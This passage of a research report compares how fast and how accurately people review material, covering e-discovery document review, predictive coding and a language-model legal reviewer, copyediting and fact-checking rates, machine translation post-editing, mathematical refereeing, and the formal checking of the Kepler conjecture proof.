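| Senior lawyers in the Facebook case (Logikcull) | 22 | Hours a judge allowed |
| Law and library students (Wang) | 28.5 | Measured |
| Contract lawyers, date order (Cole) | under 30 | Law firm's records |
| Contract lawyers, grouped by topic (Cole) | over 60 | Law firm's records |
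| Contract lawyers (DISCO) | 40 | Vendor's projection |
| Company's own lawyers (DISCO) | 50 | Vendor's projection |
| Fastest unassisted review (RAND) | about 100 | Highest claim found |
| Review with grouping software (RAND) | 200–500 | Vendors' claims |

People reading unfamiliar documents in no helpful order seem to manage 20 to 30 per hour, about half the rate firms plan for. Looking for sensitive material can be slower still. e-Discovery Team's *My Basic Plan for Document Reviews* (2013) allows for 20 files per hour when reviewers recheck the relevant documents for confidential information.

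Jianqiang Wang compared students' decisions with TREC's official answers and found no consistent relationship between speed and accuracy. Faster students were less accurate on one topic and more accurate on another, and speed was unrelated to accuracy on the other two. Eight people per topic are too few to settle the question, and the faster students may have been more skilled. Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in ability between programmers and found that faster reviews missed more.

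### Why agreement can mislead

A lawsuit comes with no agreed list of relevant documents, so researchers give the same documents to a second set of reviewers and compare the decisions. The simplest measure is the share of documents the two sets of reviewers agree on, but it is misleading when few documents are relevant.

Suppose Anna and Ben review the same 1,000 documents, and each marks 100 as relevant.

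| | Ben: relevant | Ben: not relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna: relevant | 40 | 60 |
| Anna: not relevant | 60 | 840 |

Anna and Ben agree on 880 of the 1,000 documents, or 88%. A reviewer who marked every document as irrelevant without opening any would agree with Anna on 900, more than Ben does. Of the 160 documents that Anna or Ben marked as relevant, both marked only 40, or 25%. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, call this percentage the overlap.

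A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If Anna and Ben had each picked 100 documents at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of the collection. Kappa compares their actual agreement with that:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 0 means that two reviewers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they agree perfectly.

None of these measures shows who is right. If Anna's decisions are all correct, Ben found 40 of the 100 relevant documents, so his recall is 40%. His precision, the share of the documents he marked as relevant that really are, is also 40%. If Ben's decisions are all correct instead, Anna has the same recall and precision.

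Precision also depends heavily on the share of documents that are relevant. Jianqiang Wang's law students recognised 65% of the relevant documents and 88% of the irrelevant ones. Half of his documents were relevant, so about 84% of those the students marked as relevant were. In a collection of 1,000 documents with 100 relevant ones, equally accurate students would mark 65 relevant documents and 108 irrelevant ones as relevant, for a precision of 38%.

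### Repeating the Verizon review

Roitblat and colleagues took a random sample of 5,000 documents from the Verizon review. About two years after the original review, two teams of five experienced reviewers each judged the whole sample without seeing the earlier decisions. Two companies also used their software to classify nearly all the documents in the collection. The overlaps in this table are calculated from the study's counts.

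| Comparison | Agreement on all documents | Overlap on relevant documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original lawyers and Team A | 76% | 16% |
| Original lawyers and Team B | 72% | 16% |
| Team A and Team B | 70% | 28% |
| Original lawyers and System C | 83% | 21% |
| Original lawyers and System D | 84% | 23% |

The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as relevant, while Team A marked 1,209 and Team B 1,438. Someone who marked every document as irrelevant would have agreed with the original lawyers on 90% of the sample, more than either team did. The overlap figures, which are very low, are therefore more informative than the rates of agreement.

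Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. Both systems matched the original decisions better than the two new teams did, even when agreement was measured by overlap. But this agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the original decisions were good, and Roitblat and colleagues say they don't know which documents were truly relevant. One of the systems had also learned what counted as relevant from decisions by the two new teams.

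Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, settled the 1,487 disagreements between the two teams. After his decisions, the new reviewers' final list had 955 relevant documents. The original lawyers had marked only 216 of them as relevant, a recall of 23%. They may have missed most of the relevant documents, or the new reviewers may have read the Justice Department's request much more broadly.

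The two teams score much better against the final list, with recall of 77% and 84%. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) calls this generally acceptable for human review. But the list combines the decisions the teams agreed on with Oot's choices where they disagreed, so it can't include a relevant document that both teams missed, and their true recall was probably lower.

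### Seven teams and no winner

Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* describes a larger comparison, in which a company trying to choose a document review supplier had five suppliers and a law firm review the same 28,000 documents. When the results were inconclusive, it added the decisions of another law firm. Each of the seven teams had 6 to 17 lawyers and about three hours of training on the subject. The company still couldn't choose a supplier, because it didn't consider either law firm's decisions accurate enough to serve as the standard.

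The seven teams judged each e-mail together with its attachments, as a "family". Of 12,130 families, the strictest team marked 23% as relevant and the most generous marked 54%. All seven teams agreed on 43% of the families, most of which they judged irrelevant. They all marked 1,063 families as relevant, which is 13% of the 7,960 that at least one team marked as relevant.

On average, two teams agreed on 75% of the families. Barnett and Godjevac say this closely matches the results from the Verizon documents, but the similarity is partly misleading. The seven teams marked far more documents as relevant, so less of their agreement could come from irrelevant ones. Two of these teams agreed on 75% of the families with an overlap of 55%, while the original Verizon lawyers and Team A agreed on 76% with an overlap of only 16%.

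RAND attributes disagreements among reviewers to human error in applying the criteria, not to unclear documents or requests. Grossman and Cormack found that, of the documents TREC reviewers had wrongly rejected, 65% were clearly relevant and only 4% were debatable. *Inconsistent Responsiveness* (2012), which re-examines the same TREC decisions, adds that people can disagree even when a question has a correct answer.

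Barnett and Godjevac see relevance as a matter of degree, with each team setting a different threshold. They worked for Autonomy, which sold software for this kind of work, and they recommend software that scores documents by degree. But their explanation fits the seven teams well, since careless mistakes alone would probably not lead one team to mark more than twice as many document families as another. Lawyers may also set different thresholds on purpose, depending on the opponent and the risk of handing over too much or too little.

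Clearer instructions should help with both problems. Jianqiang Wang's students were faster on the topic for which they had a list of key terms, and each had their best or second-best recall on it.

### The dispute over human review

By 2011, lawyers were debating whether to let software do most of the sorting. In predictive coding, lawyers mark a sample of documents, and a program learns from their decisions to score the rest. Grossman and Cormack's study, one of the main pieces of evidence for predictive coding, used data from TREC's 2009 exercise, in which eleven teams searched more than 800,000 e-mails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron.

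Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they expected to do best and compared them with the students and professional reviewers who had checked samples of the results. One of the teams came from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack works. Across five topics, the two teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision. The human reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, extrapolated from the samples to the whole collection.

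Keeling and colleagues object that this compared predictive coding at its best with human review at its worst. Many of the reviewers were student volunteers, and they had less supervision than reviewers in a real case would. People on the technology teams had also removed some of the software's mistakes by hand, which partly explains the high precision. Average recall across all 24 sets of results from the eleven teams was only 41%, though that average covers seven topics instead of five.

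The appeals process is a more serious problem. Technology teams could appeal a reviewer's decision to a senior lawyer, but the reviewers could not respond. The teams won about 90% of their appeals. Because TREC had sampled some groups of documents very lightly, one successful appeal could count up to 150 times as much as another. These problems make the 32% precision figure for human reviewers unreliable. On one topic, professional reviewers did about as well as the Waterloo team, with 79% recall and 89% precision.

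Keeling is a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, and his co-authors work for AT&T and a legal technology consultancy. They ran their own test on a real case with more than 10 million documents. Their software selected documents at a setting meant to capture 75% of the relevant ones, and lawyers then reviewed the selection. To check the results, experts judged a random sample of 1,602 of the selected documents without seeing the lawyers' decisions. Keeling and colleagues reported that human review raised precision from 81% to 96% and lowered recall by less than 3 percentage points.

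In a comment on the article, Grossman and Cormack (2021) pointed out that these figures were wrong. The lawyers had rejected 57 documents that the experts considered relevant, which is 3.6% of the sample. The reported precision of 96.4% is exactly 100% minus that 3.6%. But rejecting relevant documents lowers recall. Precision falls when lawyers keep irrelevant ones, and the article hadn't given that number.

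Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted the miscalculation in a reply, also titled *Humans Against the Machines*, and gave the missing number of irrelevant documents the lawyers had kept, which was 194.

| Figures from | Precision, software alone | Precision with human review | Recall, software alone | Recall with human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original article (Keeling and colleagues) | 80.7% | 96.4% | 75% | 72.3% |
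| Comment (Grossman and Cormack) | 80.7% | 89.3% | 75% | 71.7% |
| Reply (Keeling and colleagues) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 75% | 71.6% |

Both sides now agree that human review removed some irrelevant documents but also lost some relevant ones. In the sample, the lawyers removed 161 of the 355 irrelevant documents and 57 of the 1,247 relevant ones. At 50 documents per hour, reading the sample would take 32 hours, so each hour would remove about five irrelevant documents and nearly two relevant ones.

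Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose. A company handing documents to an opponent may care a great deal about not revealing sensitive documents that are irrelevant, but the opponent would rather have the relevant ones that were lost. Keeling and colleagues had written that recall matters more than precision to attorneys, regulators and courts, which makes it harder to present their result as favoring human review.

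In the reply, they add that the company's complete production had a recall of 92.7%, partly because the company handed over many attachments and related e-mails that the software had scored below the cut-off. That figure looks too high, because they subtracted the relevant documents left out of the review from the estimated total but don't appear to have subtracted the ones that the lawyers wrongly rejected.

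The experiment can't show whether people are better than software, because both processes it compares begin with software. Grossman and Cormack make this point too, though they have an interest of their own as the inventors of a rival method of technology-assisted review. The experiment is useful to a planner because it measures the effect of a human check after a program has made its selection. The check raised precision by 8 points and lowered recall by 3 or 4 points.

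Recall and precision also give every relevant document equal weight. Keeling and colleagues cite a survey with 2008 data in which major cases that went to trial involved almost 5 million pages on average, of which only 4,772 became exhibits. A review with 95% recall could still miss the e-mail that decides the case.

### Language models as reviewers

The software in that dispute learned from examples in each case. Language models can work from written instructions instead, much as a contract lawyer does. Reveal, which sells a language-model reviewer called aji, has published an evaluation by Bennett Borden, a litigator and data scientist. Reveal calls the evaluation independent and says Borden had full control over the methods and conclusions.

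The system reviewed 33,134 documents from a real case in under 12 hours. A person reviewing 25 documents per hour would need about 1,300 hours. On a validation sample of 380 documents, the system and human reviewers agreed 96.95% of the time.

That is much higher than the agreement between human teams in the earlier studies, but the Anna and Ben example shows why agreement isn't enough to judge the system. At that rate, there were about 12 disagreements in the sample. If 5% of the sample, or 19 documents, were relevant and all 12 disagreements were relevant documents the system had missed, its recall would be only 37%. If half of the sample were relevant, recall with the same 12 misses would be 94%.

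The result also depends on whether the human reviewers could see the system's decisions. Barnett and Godjevac quote a warning from medical coding research that reviewers are more likely to approve a decision than to reach the same one independently. In a fairer test, experts would judge the documents without seeing the system's decisions, and the sample would include enough documents the system rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

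Clients have a financial reason to want such a system to work. ComplexDiscovery's *The Human Core of eDiscovery* (2025) puts the usual price of a US contract reviewer at $30 to $50 per hour, which is $1.20 to $2.00 per document at 25 documents per hour. It predicts that generative AI will reduce demand for routine review, but that specialised work, such as checking for privilege, will continue to cost more.

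## What editors and referees report about their pace

Most figures for how fast freelance editors and journal referees work come from surveys and interviews, because they rarely publish timesheets. These figures don't show how many errors the editors and referees missed, but they are useful because they cover material that code inspections don't, such as prose reports and new mathematical proofs.

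### Pages per hour

The best-known rates for editing come from the Editorial Freelancers Association (EFA), most of whose members work in the United States. Its 2026 chart is based on answers from more than 1,100 members, nearly a third of the total, about their work in 2025. The EFA counts 250 words as a page, the standard in publishing and roughly half of a single-spaced page.

Academic science texts headed for publication are typically copyedited at 5 to 8 pages (1,250 to 2,000 words) per hour and proofread at 6 to 11 pages (1,500 to 2,750 words) per hour. Copyediting pace varies fairly little by subject. Members copyedit technical texts at 5 to 10 pages per hour, medical texts at 4.5 to 9 and fiction at 6 to 10.

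The prices on the same chart suggest that the true pace is near the lower end. Copyeditors of these science texts charge $50 to $65 per hour, or 3.8 to 5 cents per word. Dividing the hourly price by the price per word gives about 1,300 words per hour, or just over 5 pages, at both ends of the range. The same calculation for proofreading gives 5 to 7 pages. An editor who copyedited 8 pages per hour at 5 cents per word would earn $100 per hour, far more than the hourly prices on the chart. Some fast editors may earn that much by charging per word, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, but 5 pages per hour is a safer starting point than 8.

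Some members also have to calculate their pace from rough memories. EFA's *2023 Rates Survey*, a page about how the association collects its data, describes how members who charged a flat fee had to work out their pages per hour for the 2020 survey from the length of the text and the approximate time it took. In one of the EFA's examples, an editor spends about 20 hours on a 160-page novel, or 8 pages per hour. If the job took 27 hours, the pace was only about 6 pages per hour.

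Editors Canada's *What editors charge* gives slower rates, taken from the 2019 edition of *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a textbook by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz. The textbook allows 4 to 7 pages per hour for copyediting a standard text and 2 to 4 for a difficult one. For proofreading, it allows 6 to 9 pages per hour for a standard text and 4 to 6 for a difficult one. Specialised academic writing presumably counts as difficult, which would make the textbook's copyediting pace about half the EFA's. The textbook's rates are probably somewhat cautious, because they are meant for estimating how long a job will take, and an editor who underestimates on a fixed fee isn't paid for the extra hours.

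A report of fifty manuscript pages, or 12,500 words, would take 6 to 10 hours to copyedit at the EFA's pace and 12.5 to 25 hours at the textbook's pace for difficult text. (If the pages are single-spaced, all these figures double.) Editors Canada says an experienced freelancer typically bills 20 to 25 hours a week, and the EFA's members reported a median of 20, plus 6 on invoices and other business. A 25-hour edit therefore takes at least a full week, even if the editor has no other clients.

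### What an edit leaves unchecked

Editors Canada describes several kinds of editing. Structural editors reorganise the content, and stylistic editors clarify the meaning and remove jargon. Copyeditors correct grammar, spelling and punctuation, and check that the facts in the text are consistent. Proofreaders check the finished pages for remaining misspellings and departures from the design.

A copyeditor should therefore notice if a report puts a company's headcount at 400 on page 3 and 500 on page 30, but none of these jobs includes checking whether either number is true. Editors Canada lists fact-checking as a separate service.

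Editors can also work slowly without checking the facts. The textbook gives a pace of only 1 to 2 pages per hour for structural or stylistic editing of a difficult text, and the editor spends that time on the order of the argument and the wording.

### Fact-checking

Checking facts takes far longer than correcting prose. For *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (2018), Borel, Sheikh and colleagues collected 301 survey responses and interviewed 91 people, including editors, journalists and fact-checkers. At many magazines, a fact-checker who had no part in writing the story goes through it line by line and compares each claim with the writer's sources. The checker may also interview people again or look for new sources.

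Discover Magazine's time targets for this work were 3 to 4 hours for a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. That is 60 to 80 words per hour for the item and about 125 for the feature. Another magazine, bioGraphic, suggested 8 to 12 hours per story. At 125 words per hour, the fifty-page report would take 100 hours to check, at least ten times as long as a copyedit at the EFA's pace.

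The short item probably takes longer per word because the checker has to learn the subject and sources however short the story is. Discover's two targets would fit a fixed time of nearly 2 hours per story plus 7.5 hours per thousand words, but two data points are too few to test that. Reviewers of small code changes at Google seem to need a similar fixed time.

Wisconsin Watch's *We take facts seriously at the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism* (2016) describes an even more demanding procedure. The fact-checker numbers every fact on a printed copy of the story, and the reporter must produce printed evidence for each one. They typically spend 8 to 12 hours on this together, or 16 to 24 person-hours per story. Some early sessions with student journalists took three hours for a single page. If the page had 250 to 500 words, that is about 80 to 170 words per hour. This is close to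 Discover's targets, but those were the slowest sessions and the students were new to the process.

Judging by prices, fact-checkers go through books faster than short science stories. The agency Factual's price list, *Hire a Fact Checker*, starts at $12,000 for a nonfiction book of 70,000 to 80,000 words. Cross (2025), in *How to work with fact checkers*, says that rates often start at $50 per hour. At that rate, $12,000 pays for 240 hours, so the checker would cover about 290 to 330 words per hour. If the agency charges more per hour, the checker must work even faster. Books may contain fewer checkable facts per page, or checkers may not look up every one.

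The EFA's chart also lists a fact-checking pace of 25 pages, or 6,250 words, per hour, but this is probably wrong. It is more than twice the top speed for proofreading science texts, and it would leave less than two and a half minutes to read each page and look up everything on it. The entry has no range, unlike nearly all the editing rates, so it may come from very few people.

Even a thorough fact-check can miss important errors. Borel and colleagues quote an editor at WIRED who warns that it is easy to find a source for any conclusion. A checker who looks only at the writer's sources could approve every sentence of a story that misrepresents the research. Rolling Stone had fact-checkers when it published "A Rape on Campus", which it later retracted.

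Yield is hard to estimate from published corrections. Borel and colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97% of errors went uncorrected. A publication that prints few corrections may have excellent fact-checkers, or its editors may not know about its mistakes.

### Correcting machine translation

Translators were correcting machine translations long before language models could write reports. In this work, called post-editing, a translator compares the machine translation with the original and corrects it. A second person may then revise the result.

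Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed logs from the translation company TranslateMedia covering 90 million words and 879 translators from January 2019 to June 2021. Software recorded the speeds, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. In the middle half of jobs, translators post-edited 530 to 1,440 words per hour, compared with 330 to 820 when they translated from scratch. A second person then revised the post-edited text at 1,990 to 5,540 words per hour and the human translations at 1,200 to 3,870.

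The two stages together take about 0.9 to 2.4 person-hours per thousand words of machine translation, assuming slow post-editing goes with slow revision. But the software deleted any pause longer than two minutes. If a translator spent ten minutes reading about an unfamiliar product, those minutes would not be counted, so a budget based on these figures would allow too little time.

Outliers can make these averages misleading. English-to-Polish post-editing looked 18% faster than translating from scratch, but it was 4% slower after excluding outliers, which made up 11% of the post-editing jobs. The fastest outlier that Terribile examined was recorded at 9,721 words per hour, which must be a recording error because the translator had also changed the text considerably.

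Speeds also vary widely with the person and the text. In *Poll* (2026), a discussion on the translators' website ProZ.com, one translator reports post-editing 1,500 to 2,500 words per hour in a familiar field, but sometimes only 400 to 700 outside it. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of post-editing, lists other influences from earlier research, including machine translation quality, the translator's familiarity with the software and how similar the two languages are.

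Knowing the subject doesn't always make a reviser faster. Terribile cites an experiment by Özlem Temizöz with 20 participants and a 587-word technical text. Professional translators revised about 1,750 words per hour, and experts in the subject about 1,120. The experts may have been slower because they weren't trained translators, and they may also have noticed more that needed thought.

TranslateMedia's revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited text than on human translations, although the company paid them the same and expected the same quality for both. Terribile suggests that the post-edited text may have been better, perhaps because the originals were simpler. Or the revisers may have taken less care because they had a lower opinion of post-editing. The logs don't record how many of the errors revisers caught, so they can't show whether revisers missed more when they worked faster.

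Revisers may also change less when they expect a text to be correct. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a study in which reviewers received both raw machine translations and ones people had already corrected. The researchers expected the reviewers to change the raw translations more, but they didn't. Slator quotes a comment that the reviewers probably assumed the translations were already correct. If that is right, a final human check may add little when the reviewer thinks someone else has already corrected the text. Alternatively, the raw translations may have been good enough to need no more changes than the corrected ones.

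The table compares these rates in words per hour, assuming 250 words per page.

| Task | Words per hour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading academic science (EFA) | 1,500–2,750 | Editors' own figures |
| Copyediting academic science (EFA) | 1,250–2,000 | Editors' own figures |
| Copyediting standard text (Editors Canada) | 1,000–1,750 | Textbook |
| Copyediting difficult text (Editors Canada) | 500–1,000 | Textbook |
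| Revising post-edited machine translation (Terribile) | 1,990–5,540 | Software log, without long pauses |
| Post-editing machine translation (Terribile) | 530–1,440 | Software log, without long pauses |
| Fact-checking a book (Factual, Cross) | 290–330 | Agency's price at $50 per hour |
| Fact-checking a magazine story (Borel and colleagues) | 60–125 | Discover's targets |

### Hours per mathematics paper

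Refereeing a mathematics paper is harder than fact-checking in one respect. There may be no source to compare a new proof with, so referees have to work out for themselves whether each step follows.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 100 technical reports by referees and 95 interviews, 87 with editors of mathematics journals and 8 with people who worked for publishers. The interviewees said they spent about eight to ten hours on average refereeing a paper, or one or two working days. One said that 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing but refereeing one paper for about six weeks. Six five-day weeks would be 120 hours at four hours of refereeing a day, or 240 at eight.

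Anyone budgeting for many reviews needs the average time per paper, which a few long reviews can raise well above the typical time. If nine papers out of ten take 9 hours each and the tenth takes 50, the average is about 13 hours, nearly 50% more than the typical 9. People who describe their usual reviews may leave out the long ones and so understate the average.

The most prestigious journals split refereeing into two steps. Editors first ask several senior mathematicians for quick opinions on whether the result is important. If the opinions are favourable, the editors ask someone else, often a younger mathematician, to check the proof. Checking takes so long that they usually ask only one person to do it.

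### What referees read and what they skip

Referees usually start by working out the overall structure of a proof and then look for the steps everything else depends on, rather than reading line by line. A referee who has worked on the same problem may already know where the difficulty is. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because that was where the new idea had to be.

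They also look closely at anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong or methods that seem too weak to prove it. One interviewee would check every word if the writing suddenly became careless or the level of detail changed.

Referees often skip steps that look routine. One interviewee had recently refereed a 34-page paper, read the first part carefully and found it excellent, and then simply believed the second part because it was plausible. This saves a lot of time, but mistakes may survive in the skipped steps, as Greiffenhagen points out, because the author probably found those steps obvious too.

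Editors at newspapers and online news sites do something similar. Several told Borel and colleagues that they use a "sniff test", checking a claim only if it sounds wrong. The method works well for errors that surprise an experienced person, but badly for errors that sound right.

The problems referees find are usually gaps, places where they can't see how one step leads to the next. The author can often fill a gap by explaining more. But when Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of his questions exposed a serious flaw that Wiles could not immediately repair. Katz had missed the flaw earlier, when Wiles lectured on the proof.

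Some reviews end without a verdict. One interviewee spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they didn't believe the proof but couldn't find a mistake in it. The person who asked for such a review still doesn't know whether the result is true, despite the hours spent on it.

### Trusting the author

Referees also save time by trusting authors they know. Mathematics journals usually tell the referee who wrote the paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that people read more or less carefully depending on the author. A referee may skim an argument by someone whose papers have held up for years, but check a recent PhD graduate's much more closely. One editor said the system would break down if referees had to be equally strict with every paper.

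This trust has limits. Referees pay more attention when an author moves into an unfamiliar area, and authors can get a reputation for sloppy work. One editor said the hardest cases are papers by very good mathematicians on difficult, technical subjects, where everyone believes the result but the proof has a subtle flaw.

The usual eight to ten hours therefore depend partly on trust that some authors have earned over a career. A referee with no reason to trust the author would need longer to reach the same confidence, but nobody in Greiffenhagen's study estimated how much longer.

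Smaller studies that Greiffenhagen summarises also found that referees don't all check everything. In 2014, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians, who disagreed about whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors. In 2010, Christian Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors. Only about half expected referees to check all the details of a proof, and about half thought referees did this checking well. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically checked a result in detail only if it looked surprising or suspicious.

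These samples are small, but they agree with Greiffenhagen's interviews. An editor who receives a report recommending publication may not know how much of the proof the referee read. Some reports admit that the referee didn't check everything, while others say only that the proof seems correct.

### Whether referees should certify proofs

In *How to referee a math paper*, Rowland (2024) argues that certifying correctness isn't the referee's job. Rowland has refereed more than 90 papers and felt bad about most of the reports. The authors had worked on their proofs for months, while Rowland could spare a few days at most and more often hours. In that time, a referee can't expect to understand a complicated argument better than the people who wrote it, unless the referee has already worked with all the same ideas.

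Rowland recommends that referees spend the time on what readers need, by checking whether the title is accurate, the notation is clear, and the paper has enough examples and explains the idea behind each proof. An outsider can judge these things well, sometimes better than an expert. Rowland would be glad if a referee found a mistake in a proof, but regards this as a bonus, like spotting a typo.

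Most of the editors in Greiffenhagen's study agreed that authors are responsible for their own proofs, but still wanted referees to be fairly confident that the result was right. One put the author's responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%, knowing that the total was more than 100%. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines require a referee to be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate.

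Rowland's case is strongest where authors have the training to check their own proofs and a reputation to lose. It is less convincing when nobody has checked the proof competently, because then the referee may be the only safeguard. A planner who wants a proof certified should say so when asking for the review and pay for the extra time, because a referee who shares Rowland's view may otherwise send useful comments on the notation without checking that the proof is correct.

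Rowland suggests trying a theorem on a few examples, which could help with certification. Many of the false theorems that Rowland has seen had nothing wrong with the proof, but the authors had misstated the theorem, so it claimed something other than what they meant. Trying examples is a better way to catch this than reading the proof carefully, and it may be much quicker.

### Referees in other fields

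Referees in most other fields report spending less time. Greiffenhagen cites studies in which the time ranges from 2 to 6 hours per paper. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey on the cost of peer review, found a median of 4 hours for a first review, with the middle half of answers between 3 and 6. Reviewing a revised version took another 2 hours, so a paper that goes through one revision takes about 6 hours of each reviewer's time.

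Evaluators at The Unjournal, which pays experts to assess research papers publicly, spend about as long as mathematicians do, though most of them work in economics and other social sciences. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of 8 hours and an average of 9.6 from more than 100 evaluations, with a range of 3 to 32 hours. The longer times that mathematicians report therefore don't necessarily mean that mathematics papers are about twice as hard to referee.

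Payment and the kind of person who volunteers for such work may each explain some of the difference from ordinary peer review. Part of the 8 hours also went on a form in which evaluators have to give ratings with ranges of uncertainty. Some complained that there were too many questions after they had already written a report. The time a referee spends seems to depend on what the organiser asks for and pays for, as well as on the subject.

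None of these surveys measured yield, so they can't show whether longer reviews are better. The medical reviewers who read papers with planted errors found only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Mathematics editors said referees rarely find a mistake serious enough to destroy a result, which could mean that such mistakes are rare or that referees miss them. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought large mistakes were uncommon in published papers, but the article also quotes an editor who said, half-jokingly, that half of all published mathematics papers are flawed.

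### Why hours per paper don't give pages per hour

The referees' hours can't be reliably turned into a rate, because Greiffenhagen doesn't match the typical eight to ten hours with the lengths of the papers. If the papers averaged 15 pages, the rate would be 1.5 to 1.9 pages per hour, and if they averaged 40, it would be 4 to 5. A 34-page paper that took ten hours would work out at 3.4 pages per hour, about the pace for copyediting a difficult text.

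Even if a referee recorded both hours and pages, the average rate would be misleading. Suppose someone spends 8 hours on 4 crucial pages and 2 hours skimming the other 30. The average is 3.4 pages per hour, but the referee checked the crucial pages at half a page per hour and barely checked the rest. A 34-page proof in which every page is crucial would take 68 hours at the careful pace, rather than the 10 hours estimated from the average.

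The reported hours are also approximate. "One or two working days" could mean anything from 8 to 16 hours, and people may count time when they weren't concentrating on the paper or forget time they spent thinking about it away from their desks. Eight to ten hours is a reasonable allowance for one referee's first report on an ordinary mathematics paper by human authors, if the planner needs an expert's opinion on whether the proof is plausible rather than a check of every step.

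## How long it has taken to check major proofs

A referee can form an opinion of an ordinary mathematics paper in eight to ten hours. Mathematicians have spent far longer on a few famous proofs because they wanted to be certain of them. Nobody seems to have recorded the hours, but these cases give a rough idea of how much work checking can take and what reduces it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof in 1637, but Andrew Wiles published the first valid one in 1995. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) says that Wiles's proof was about 129 pages long, relied on many earlier results and took months of painstaking work to verify.

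Greiffenhagen cites Simon Singh's book on Fermat's Last Theorem, which describes how two referees spent a whole summer on Wiles's proof and e-mailed him questions every day. If the summer lasted twelve weeks and each referee worked on the proof for four hours a day, five days a week, they spent 480 hours between them. That is about 50 times what one referee usually spends on a paper. The total can't be converted into pages per hour, because the referees were reading an earlier version than the published 129 pages, and perhaps only part of it.

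Nick Katz's questions exposed a flaw in the proof Wiles submitted in 1993. Wiles repaired it with a former student, Richard Taylor, and the repaired proof then needed checking too. Plans for checking a difficult proof should therefore allow time for a second round and for the author to answer questions.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with a long mathematical text and three large computer calculations. The full proof didn't appear in print until 2006. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) attributes the delay to the referees' difficulties in verifying a complex computer proof.

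The referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". They became strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they couldn't reliably check every step. The journal published the proof without their complete certification. The eight years are elapsed time and don't measure how many hours the referees worked. Still, the case shows that a determined group of experts can spend a long time on a proof and end up with only a strong opinion about whether it is correct.

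Later work found hundreds of small errors in the proof and a more serious one in its most technical part, which Hales and five colleagues corrected. The theorem still held, so the referees' opinion was right, but checking selected assertions is a weak test of a proof.

### Eleven years on a formal proof

In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program, called a proof assistant, to check every step back to the axioms. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) calls converting a traditional proof into a formal one "a large labor-intensive undertaking".

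Flyspeck mainly used a proof assistant called HOL Light, which builds every proof from ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. The core program that enforces them is only a few hundred lines long, so experts can examine it very carefully once and then rely on it for every proof it checks.

The project finished in 2014, and its official account has 22 authors. Hales and colleagues don't say how many person-years it took, but five PhD theses were directly related to it. At three years each, they would total 15 person-years, or about 27,000 hours, although some of that time went into methods that other projects could also use. The whole project may well have taken several times as many hours.

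Much of the work was rewriting. The team replaced the original proof with a new version, the "blueprint", which divided up space in a simpler way and stated every assumption. They also wrote an 84-page appendix of missing details. Flyspeck therefore proves the theorem, but doesn't show that the 1998 proof was free of errors.

The computer checking took little time by comparison. A computer could check the main argument in about five hours. The hardest calculation, a set of more than 23,000 inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on 32 processors. Radboud University repeated that calculation later the same year and got identical results. Repeating a formal check takes very little expert time, unlike a second referee's review, which has to start from the beginning.

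### What people still have to check

A proof assistant can check that a theorem follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses to confirm that the theorem is the one people meant.

In Flyspeck, a "packing" is a set of points in space, the centres of balls of radius 1, with no two points less than 2 apart. The formal theorem says that for every packing there is a number *c* such that a spherical container of any radius *r* of at least 1 holds at most

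π*r*³ ÷ √18 + *cr*²

of these points. A reviewer has to work out why this is Kepler's conjecture. Each ball has 1/*r*³ of the container's volume, so dividing by *r*³ turns the number of balls into the share of space they fill, which is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As the container grows, *c*/*r* shrinks to nothing and leaves π/√18, or about 74%.

A mathematician could probably check the theorem's formal statement in minutes. The check matters because if someone had typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition of a packing, the computer could still have accepted a proof, but of a much weaker theorem. Terms such as "square root" and "distance" need checking too. To help, Hales and colleagues list simple facts that follow from their definitions, such as that squaring the square root of a positive number gives back the number.

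The reviewer should also run the proof files to confirm that they produce the stated theorem, look for added axioms, and make sure nobody has tampered with the proof assistant. Mark Adams, who described this audit for Flyspeck, advises auditors to assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent error is unlikely.

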